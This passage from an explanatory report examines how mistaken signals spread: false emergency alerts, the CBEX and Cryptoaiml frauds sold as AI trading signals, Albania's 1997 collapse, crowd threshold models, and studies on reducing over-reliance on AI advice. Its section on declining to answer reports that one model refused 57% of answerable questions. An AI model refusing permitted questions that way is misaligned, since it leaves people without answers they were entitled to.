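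Other sources helped when they didn't share the fault. Waze showed the German motorways as open, Brazil's seismometers recorded no earthquake, and four people in the Hawaii interviews concluded the alert was false because they heard no sirens. By contrast, ShakeAlert's false warning reached people through a federal alert system, an earthquake app and their phones' operating systems. Someone who saw it in two places might have thought the second confirmed the first, although both came from the same mistake. DeYoung recommends sending warnings through several channels, which makes people more likely to believe true warnings but would also make false ones more convincing.

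Official corrections worked best when someone had the authority to send them. Los Angeles County cancelled its alert in under three minutes. Hawaii took 38 minutes to text people a correction because local officials thought they needed federal approval, and the drill plans included no procedure for an all-clear message. An emergency agency can send a correction to everyone who got its warning, but someone who reads a wrong answer from a chatbot and puts the phone away usually won't receive one.

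A correction also helps only if it arrives before people have done something they can't undo. Drivers who leave a motorway can rejoin it, and people in Hawaii had hours to learn that Grok was wrong about the tsunami. But after an earthquake close to shore, the first wave can arrive within minutes, which leaves little time for a correction.

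## When do losses from bad signals lead to public disorder?

Losing money to a bad signal rarely makes people riot. Nobody appears to have traced public disorder to an AI model's mistaken investment advice, and the nearest cases are frauds whose organisers only claimed to use AI. One ended with crowds breaking into offices in Nigeria, while a similar one in the United States led to no reported unrest. In Albania in 1997, the failure of pyramid schemes unrelated to AI brought down the government. The amount each person loses seems to matter less than how many people lose money at the same time and whether they have someone nearby to blame.

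### The CBEX collapse in Nigeria

CBEX was an online platform that promised to double investors' money in about a month. Its website advertised cryptocurrency trading with AI-powered signals, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. New users paid in at least $100 and joined a Telegram group where the organisers posted the signals. Users copied each signal into the CBEX app, which added tokens to their balance.

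These looked like action signals, and following them seemed to work every time. But according to TechCabal's *‘CBEX’ promised to double Nigerians’ money*, the trading was fake and the organisers paid earlier investors with later investors' money, which made CBEX a Ponzi scheme. Users earned bonuses for recruiting others, and some said they had to bring in at least 12 people before they could withdraw profits.

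Schemes like this tend to fail suddenly. Suppose people pay in $1 million in the first month, and each month's investors want double their money back a month later. The organisers then need $2 million from new investors in the second month, $4 million in the third and $512 million in the tenth. At $300 each, that last sum would take 1.7 million new investors. The organisers can last longer if people leave their balances in the app, but when the money runs out, everyone still in the scheme loses at the same time.

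CBEX began operating in Nigeria in July 2024 and lasted nine months. On 9 April 2025, a popular user of X warned that it looked like a Ponzi scheme and would soon crash, and over a million people saw the post. By the next day, users were reporting that they couldn't withdraw money. The warning was accurate and may have set off the final rush to withdraw, although the scheme would have failed eventually without it. CBEX blamed "system upgrades" and promised access by 15 April, but by 14 April many users saw a balance of zero. The organisers then asked for a "verification" fee of $100 to unlock $1,000.

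A crowd looted furniture and equipment from the CBEX office in Ibadan, a large city in the south-west. No staff were there, according to TRT Afrika's *CBEX* (2025), and police went to guard CBEX offices elsewhere in the country. In Lagos, investors forced open the main gate of another empty office at about 9 a.m. on 16 April but couldn't get into the inner rooms. Armed police arrived about an hour later, according to Osun Defender's *Aggrieved Investors Break Into Lagos CBEX Office After Trading Platform Crash*. TechCabal mentions videos of investors ransacking offices in both cities, so the damage in Lagos may have been greater than Osun Defender reported.

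The harm to individuals was probably much worse than the damage to the offices. One man at the Lagos office said that a pensioner had died of shock and that he had heard of a suicide. These claims are second-hand, but many people clearly lost savings they needed. Another investor there, Segun, had invested $1,700 from a cooperative loan that he still had to repay.

Nigeria's financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave its preliminary findings on 17 April in *CBEX(Crypto Bridge Exchange) / Super Technology/ ST Technologies International Ltd* (2025). The commission had never registered CBEX or its affiliates. It found that CBEX had used promotions to appear legitimate, promised implausibly high guaranteed returns, failed to honour withdrawals and abruptly closed its offices. The statement doesn't mention AI.

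### How much Nigerians lost

News reports widely put the losses at 1.3 trillion naira, or roughly $850 million. Much of the support for that figure comes from one security analyst, Taiwo Owolabi, who traced payments to a cryptocurrency wallet. According to allAfrica, he found at least $857 million in it. Channels TV's *What You Should Know About Digital Trading Platform CBEX* instead gives $847 million as the total volume stolen so far.

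Techsoma's *CBEX Collapse* instead describes the 1.3 trillion naira as the total of the inflated balances that users saw in the app, but it gives no source for this. If this is right, users had paid in much less. TechCabal withdrew its report of a loss above 1 trillion naira and said it could verify losses of only hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An investor's balance, payments and losses can differ a great deal. Suppose someone pays in $100, withdraws $200 a month later and then pays the $200 back in. If the app shows a balance of $400 when the scheme fails, the investor has paid in $300 in total but lost only $100. Owolabi said that CBEX users often did put their withdrawals back in, so even an accurate record of payments into the wallet could greatly overstate the loss. Balances also overstated losses in Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme in the United States, where customers' last statements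 showed about $65 billion but their net losses were below $20 billion.

There is another reason to doubt the 1.3 trillion. Nigeria's deposit insurer estimated in 2022 that Nigerians had lost 911 billion naira to all Ponzi schemes over 23 years, so CBEX alone would have taken more than the rest put together. (The naira has lost much of its value since then, which makes this less implausible than it sounds.)

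The true loss could be anywhere from under $1 million to several hundred million dollars. But even $857 million would be less than 0.5% of Nigeria's annual national income of roughly $200 billion.

### A similar fraud without unrest

On 29 September 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued two companies behind the platform Cryptoaiml. The agency's complaint, quoted in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026), alleges that the companies took about $12.5 million from more than 300 small investors between August 2024 and March 2025. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

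According to the complaint, the fraudsters ran WhatsApp groups in which they posed as real financial professionals, including the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. They claimed that their AI-generated trading signals were 98% accurate and promised to cover any losses. Investors saw their balances grow, but "no trading took place on the Cryptoaiml Platform." Like CBEX users, those who tried to withdraw learned that their accounts were "locked" and that they would have to pay to unlock them.

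Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that supposed advisers in the chats offered AI-generated stock tips. Investors therefore seem to have received tips of some kind, although the subheading above Romero's article refers to AI trading signals "that never existed." The trading didn't exist, and perhaps the AI didn't either.

The average loss was about $40,000, several times the largest loss that any investor at the Lagos office described. Yet there were no reports of unrest. Americans are richer on average, but the losses must still have hurt, because some of these investors had sold retirement savings or employee stock options to take part.

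A more likely reason is that the victims had no way to form a crowd. There were three hundred of them across the United States, an average of about six per state, and they presumably discovered the fraud on different days, when they tried to withdraw. Neither company did business at the addresses it had listed, so the victims had no office to gather at. The organisers were probably overseas, according to the US regulator's announcement (Newsfile, *SEC Charges Multiple Entities in Fraud Schemes Totaling at Least $15 Million*, 2026).

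The victims may not have known one another. According to Claims Journal, some people in the chats who boasted of their gains were only posing as investors. But CBEX's Telegram groups had so many real investors that one man who opened his group after the crash found thousands of angry messages.

### AI as a sales claim

At most, these two frauds show what can happen when people trust signals they believe come from AI. No model misread the market in either one, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI gives bad financial advice.

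Even that is uncertain, because investors had many other reasons to believe the organisers. Okikiola Abdul, who put $300 into CBEX, had suspected it was a Ponzi scheme until a close friend who had used the platform for six months convinced him. Segun saw a well-furnished office with certificates on the wall, apparently from Nigeria's stock exchange and its financial crimes agency. Cryptoaiml borrowed the names of well-known firms and showed investors a filing it had made with the US regulator as proof that it was legitimate.

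Fraudsters have also attracted many people without AI. MMM, a Ponzi scheme that promised 30% a month, drew in more than three million Nigerians before it crashed in 2016. To find out how much an AI claim adds to an offer's appeal, researchers would have to show people the same offer with and without the claim.

Losses from a real model error would also reach people differently. Someone who buys a bad share on a chatbot's advice still owns the share and can sell it for something, whereas CBEX's investors all found their accounts empty within a few days. Small investors who trade on AI advice may make prices slightly more volatile, but that is unlikely to lead them to protest. A chatbot's false claim that a particular bank is about to fail seems more dangerous, because people who believe it have a reason to go to the same branches on the same day.

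### Albania in 1997

The clearest case of investment losses destroying public order comes from Albania and did not involve AI. In the mid-1990s, the country had only recently left communism and its banks worked badly, so many people lent their savings to private companies that promised high interest. Some of these companies had real businesses, while others were pure pyramid schemes. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000), by Christopher Jarvis of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes them.

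The companies competed for money by raising their rates. In July 1996, one of them offered 10% a month, and by November another promised to triple investors' money in three months. People sold their houses to invest, and farmers sold their livestock.

According to the IMF, about two-thirds of Albania's population invested in the schemes. At their peak, the schemes owed investors a nominal sum equal to almost half of the country's annual national income. As with CBEX, that sum was more than people had paid in, because it included promised interest. Relative to the economy, it was about a hundred times as large as the highest estimate for CBEX.

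The first scheme stopped paying in November 1996. When two schemes went bankrupt in January 1997, people began to riot. By March, the government had lost control of the south, many soldiers and police officers had deserted, and people had looted about a million weapons from the armouries. The government resigned. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

Distrust of the government probably contributed to the disorder in Albania, along with the losses. The opposition had accused the governing party of rigging the 1996 election, and several of the companies had given money to that party's campaign. The authorities had also been slow to warn people about the schemes. Investors therefore had reason to blame the state as well as the companies, and their losses could add to existing political anger. If people had trusted the government, the same losses might have led to large protests and an election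 defeat instead.

### Why similar crowds behave differently

Even if two groups have lost the same amount and are equally angry, one may riot while the other goes home. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains this with a model in which each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join in.

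Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person would still break a window, but nobody else would be willing to be the second rioter, so the riot would involve one person instead of 100. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful apart from one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

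Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how much the thresholds vary) is 12.2, about six people riot. If it is 12.3, nearly everyone does. A survey of how angry people are on average could therefore miss a small difference in variation that determines how many people riot.

This may help explain the CBEX break-ins. Investors in Ibadan and Lagos lost money to the same scheme in the same week, yet the Ibadan crowd emptied an office while the Lagos crowd, according to the most detailed account, got no further than the gate. If the model is right, the two crowds need not have differed in any important way, though the Lagos office may have had stronger doors or the police there may have come sooner.

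Whether disorder spreads in a larger crowd depends less on any one person. Suppose 10,000 people gather, and for each number from 0 to 99, 100 of them will join in once that many others have. Making one person more cautious would change nothing, because 99 others have the same threshold. A larger crowd is also more likely to include someone willing to start. If one investor in 1,000 would force a door even if no one else did, a crowd of 50 has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and a crowd of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance.

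The model is better at explaining riots than at predicting them. Nobody can measure people's thresholds beforehand, and thresholds can change within minutes as police arrive or rumours spread. The model also assumes that people can see how many others have joined. Videos from Ibadan may have had some effect on investors in Lagos, but the model has no rule for weighing rioters seen on video against rioters seen in person.

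### Conditions that make disorder more likely

The table compares the three cases with Nigeria's MMM scheme. The MMM figures come from allAfrica, which reports hardship and suicides, but no riots, after the scheme collapsed.

| Case | People who invested | Size of the losses | When people lost access | Who was nearby to blame | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, 1997 | About two-thirds of the population | Nominally almost half of national income | Over a few months | The companies and the government | Armed uprising, about 2,000 deaths |
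| CBEX, 2025 | Thousands, perhaps many more | Unknown, but less than half of 1% of national income | Within days | Local offices and promoters | Looting and a break-in |
| MMM, 2016 | More than 3 million | About 18 billion naira | At about the same time | Hardly anyone | None reported |
| Cryptoaiml, 2024–25 | More than 300 | $12.5 million | Probably one by one | Nobody | None reported |

How far disorder can spread probably depends most on the share of the population that loses money. In a country where two-thirds of people have invested, many police officers and soldiers will have lost money too, or have parents who did. That may be one reason so many deserted in Albania. In Nigeria, most of the officers who guarded CBEX's offices had presumably never used it.

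The size of each person's loss also matters. MMM cost its three million Nigerian investors an average of about 6,000 naira, then worth roughly $20 at the official exchange rate. Some people lost far more, but most investors probably had little reason to risk arrest. Large losses alone are not enough to cause unrest, however. The Cryptoaiml investors lost about $40,000 each without any reported unrest.

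Crowds form more easily when people suffer losses at the same time. If 5,000 people in a city discover a fraud over two years, about seven will find out and get angry each day, and they will rarely meet. If they all discover it on a Monday, hundreds might gather outside the same office by Wednesday.

A crowd also needs a target it can reach. CBEX had recruited people through local offices, and people attacked these offices even after the staff had left. MMM's members mostly paid one another directly, so there was no obvious building to attack, and the person who had taken someone's money might have been another victim. If an AI company's chatbot gave disastrous advice, the company would be easy to blame, but most users would live in a different country from its offices.

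Finally, people are probably less likely to riot if they expect the authorities to act. The US regulator has asked a court to make the Cryptoaiml companies give up their profits with interest, although it sued about 18 months after the alleged fraud ended. Nigeria's institutions did less well but did not collapse. Its financial crimes agency had published a list of 58 Ponzi schemes in March, and it promised to help CBEX's victims recover their money. In Lagos, the police came within an hour. Albania's government had let the schemes there grow until their failure threatened the state.

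Most of this is inferred from four cases, which are too few to show how much each of the five conditions contributes, especially since Albania met all of them. The countries also differed in wealth, politics and the supply of weapons. Albania is famous because it went so badly, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

Romania is a counterexample. Its Caritas pyramid scheme attracted at least two million people, by most estimates, in a country of about 23 million. Romania had also recently left communism and had weak financial regulation, but nothing like Albania's uprising followed when Caritas failed in 1994. A fair test of these conditions would list all failed schemes, including those that ended quietly, and compare how often each condition was present with and without unrest. Many of them could come from Nigeria, where most of the schemes that took those 911 billion naira failed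 without the state losing control of public order.

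## What reduces over-reliance and shared error?

People over-rely on an AI system's advice somewhat less when the system shows that it is unsure, or when they have to decide for themselves before seeing its answer. General warnings do very little. Aviation and finance have older remedies for missing guidance and shared mistakes, but there is little evidence on how well these would work for AI advice, and some of them reduce accuracy.

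### Showing that the system is unsure

In the experiment *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For two groups, half of these answers began with an expression of doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but..."). The table shows how often people answered correctly.

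| What people saw | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| Plain AI answers | 89% | 33% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 90% | 48% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 89% | 40% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to its wrong answers. With plain answers, these people would be better off using the AI only if it were wrong less than about 25% of the time. That limit rises to just over 40% when the AI expresses doubt this way.

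The researchers added the doubtful phrases at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. A system that expressed doubt mainly when its answers were wrong should do better. The phrases also seem to have made people more careful in general. Even when a wrong answer had no doubtful phrase, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt.

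Much of the harm probably came from people no longer looking things up. People without the AI said they searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw plain answers.

The main drawback of first-person doubt is that it made people less willing to use the system. People who saw it scored 2.9 out of 5 for willingness, compared with 3.3 for those who saw plain answers. A company might therefore lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounds more certain.

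Other ways of showing an AI's uncertainty can increase over-reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Another format led people to check outside sources less, perhaps because they treated the AI's own ratings as a check.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses, which might seem like an honest way to show doubt, were more likely to follow the model when its first choice was wrong than those who saw its standard output. With the list, they followed the wrong choice 63% of the time when the model's explanation was correct and 80% when the explanation was wrong too, compared with 25% and 31% for the standard output. The model may have misdiagnosed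 different cases in each group, which could account for part of the gap.

Explanations can also be too long. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that detailed explanations add to the burden on busy clinicians, who may then take mental shortcuts and trust the system too much.

### Declining to answer

A system that declines to answer a question can't mislead anyone about it, and declining could also reduce shared error. If a chatbot doesn't answer questions about whether a bank is safe, its users have to consult other sources, and they probably won't all choose the same one.

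Unfortunately, people seem to prefer a false answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct and false answers to 18 questions, and most groups also saw some refusals. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when the system refused two questions out of 18. When it refused four, the improvement could have been due to chance. Refusing some questions also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate, so a company would get little credit for its caution. However, the participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers.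 Someone deciding whether to take a drug might value a refusal more.

Refusals can also leave people without correct answers. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one of Meta's older models had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57% of the answerable questions.

An AI that occasionally declines to give advice may make confident people more open to its advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, withholding advice raised acceptance of the AI's advice on the last two decisions from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

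The researchers think that people who consider themselves experts tire of weighing advice on every decision. But the AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether declining advice reduces over-reliance. If the advice had been wrong, accepting it more often would have done harm.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an answer, such as having them commit to a view first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing it were more accurate than people who saw it first. When the AI was right, deciding first seemed to make people less accurate in one experiment, but the difference wasn't significant in the other,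 larger one.

The benefit is partly built into the comparison, since an error can't influence a verdict that someone has already given. The practical effect depends on whether people then keep to their own view. In a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, medical students chose a diagnosis and then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the alternative. They switched in only about 15% of cases. Such stubbornness protects people from bad advice, but would also make them ignore good advice.

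In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy mental effort, who may be the ones who need it most.

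A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, says professionals may tolerate such interruptions when the stakes are high, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort. Attention signals may be a gentler alternative, since they gave expert chess players most of the benefit of being told the best move.

Newer research on forcing is less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group identified the assumptions behind each plan, a second predicted what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

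The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. It did significantly better than the group that considered changed steps, but not significantly better than the group with no extra task. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people, that last result even seems to be reversed. People rated the question about changed steps as more helpful, although it worked worse, so companies that choose safeguards by asking users what they like may pick less effective ones.

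### Warnings and training

Kıyak and colleagues mainly tested the familiar notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The 186 students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. This is only modest evidence against such notices, because the students followed the advice so rarely that a warning had little to prevent. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake.

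Stronger instructions haven't done much better. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, but only one showed a benefit. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 imaginary medical chats. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the chats also differed in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

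Even substantial training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Giving people a better reason to check may be more effective. Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, and making checks visible to others was the best remedy in Biswas's simulation.

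### Measuring over-reliance before release

Remedies that look sensible fail often enough that companies need to test them on real users before release. Waiting for incident reports would be slower and less informative, because people report only the errors they notice.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measures of over-reliance. The simplest is how often people's final answers match the AI's, but this includes agreement that would have happened anyway. In the medical-question experiment, people who saw plain AI answers agreed with them 81% of the time, while people who never saw those answers gave the same ones 58% of the time.

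It is better to ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical answers, researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's answer of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way to the AI's answer, so their weight of advice is 0.3. This measures how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they should. Testers can check that by planting errors and comparing how often people follow right and wrong answers. People who follow 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones are barely distinguishing between the two.

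Chatbots are harder to test because a long answer may be partly right, its influence may build up over a conversation, and a question about a career may have no correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in a person's final draft, tracking its influence from turn to turn and recording whether people check sources. For personal advice, they suggest finding out days or weeks later whether people achieved what they wanted.

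People's behaviour can also reveal over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model with planted misinformation for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. A company might be able to spot these habits in ordinary use without misleading anyone.

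These tests mostly study one user at a time, so a chatbot could pass them and still give a million people the same false answer. To look for shared error, a company could ask its chatbot the same question in hundreds of wordings, while posing as different kinds of users, and count how often it makes the same mistake. This would be cheap because it needs no human participants.

### Practice and fallbacks

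Under section 121.423 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, airline pilots must practise flying manually in a simulator in several difficult situations, including slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. It is hard to tell how many accidents this training prevents, because airlines have made many other safety improvements.

Other organisations could practise working without AI and lose little time. If AI saves an office a fifth of its staff time, the office would lose about 1% of its staff time by working without AI one day in 20. A hospital might also be less accurate on those days, so it would be safer to practise on simulated cases.

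Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. If an outside technology provider supports a critical function, they must also have a plan to stop using that provider. Before signing such a contract, they must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace.

A bank can't easily see how many of its rivals depend on the same provider, so DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important providers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

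DORA is a reasonable model for other essential services, but it mainly addresses whether technology keeps working securely. Two banks could have excellent exit plans and still act on the same wrong forecast. DORA also does not require a backup for people who use a chatbot at home.

### Stopping everyone from making the same mistake

Spreading people across several AI models can reduce shared error but do more harm than good overall. Suppose the best model is wrong on 1% of questions and the second best on 2%, with an error correlation of 0.4. If half the population moves from the best model to the second best, the share of questions on which everyone is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.6%. But the average number of mistakes rises by half, and the share of questions on which at least half the population is wrong rises from 1% to 2.4%.

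Splitting people across the models does about 4% more harm than having everyone use the best one, even if harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes. Splitting helps more if the models are equally accurate or their errors overlap less. An official warning, a sensor reading or a knowledgeable person is therefore often a better second source than another chatbot.

Providers could also stagger their recommendations. In the earlier road example, a false closure notice raises the average journey to 55 minutes if it diverts everyone, compared with 25.6 minutes if it diverts only a fifth of the main-road drivers. But if the closure is real, the other 600 drivers will reach a barrier. If each loses 10 minutes turning back, the average journey becomes six minutes longer. Staggering therefore shortens journeys on average only if more than about 17% of closure notices are false. A navigation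 app would probably do better to check whether phones are still moving along the "closed" road before it diverts anyone.

When people have already started to act on a mistake, a pause can limit the damage. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, halt it again if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. Halts give people time to check the news, but can also make them rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after prices had twice fallen quickly through both limits. A halt is also of little use if investors spend it asking the same chatbot and get the same wrong answer.

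Fast correction has fewer drawbacks. After the false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency agency set up a quick way to cancel a mistaken warning. An AI company could message everyone who had received a dangerous wrong answer, much as carmakers contact owners when they recall faulty cars. The company would have to search private conversations to find those people, so this is probably best reserved for emergencies.

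The US federal alert system accepts messages only from authorised agencies, which makes it harder for an outsider to send a fake alert. This authentication would not have stopped the false alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles, because they came from genuine agencies. Hawaii now requires two people to approve a missile alert, which guards against one person's mistake but adds a short delay.

### Human oversight in EU law

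Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, two people must usually confirm each match separately, although the same match may mislead both.

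Companies don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Companies that provide or use AI must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

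Article 14 will do little about most of the signals that ordinary people follow, because navigation apps, search summaries and general chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category.

Critics also doubt that human oversight works where the law does require it. In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He also argued that such policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. Experiments lend considerable support to his conclusion. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, and knowing about automation bias does not guarantee that people will resist it.

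One reply is that Article 14 places the duty on the companies that design the systems, and they can use designs that work better than warning people to be vigilant. Imperfect oversight may also be better than none, since those radiologists still got nearly half the mammograms right despite the wrong suggestions. Ibrahim and colleagues add that AI systems will need human oversight for legal and social reasons even as they improve, and that regulators need precise measures of over-reliance to enforce their rules.

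Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. He would require agencies to give evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The EU's standards committee is still writing the detailed standards for high-risk systems and could ask companies for the same kind of evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch in a normal working day.
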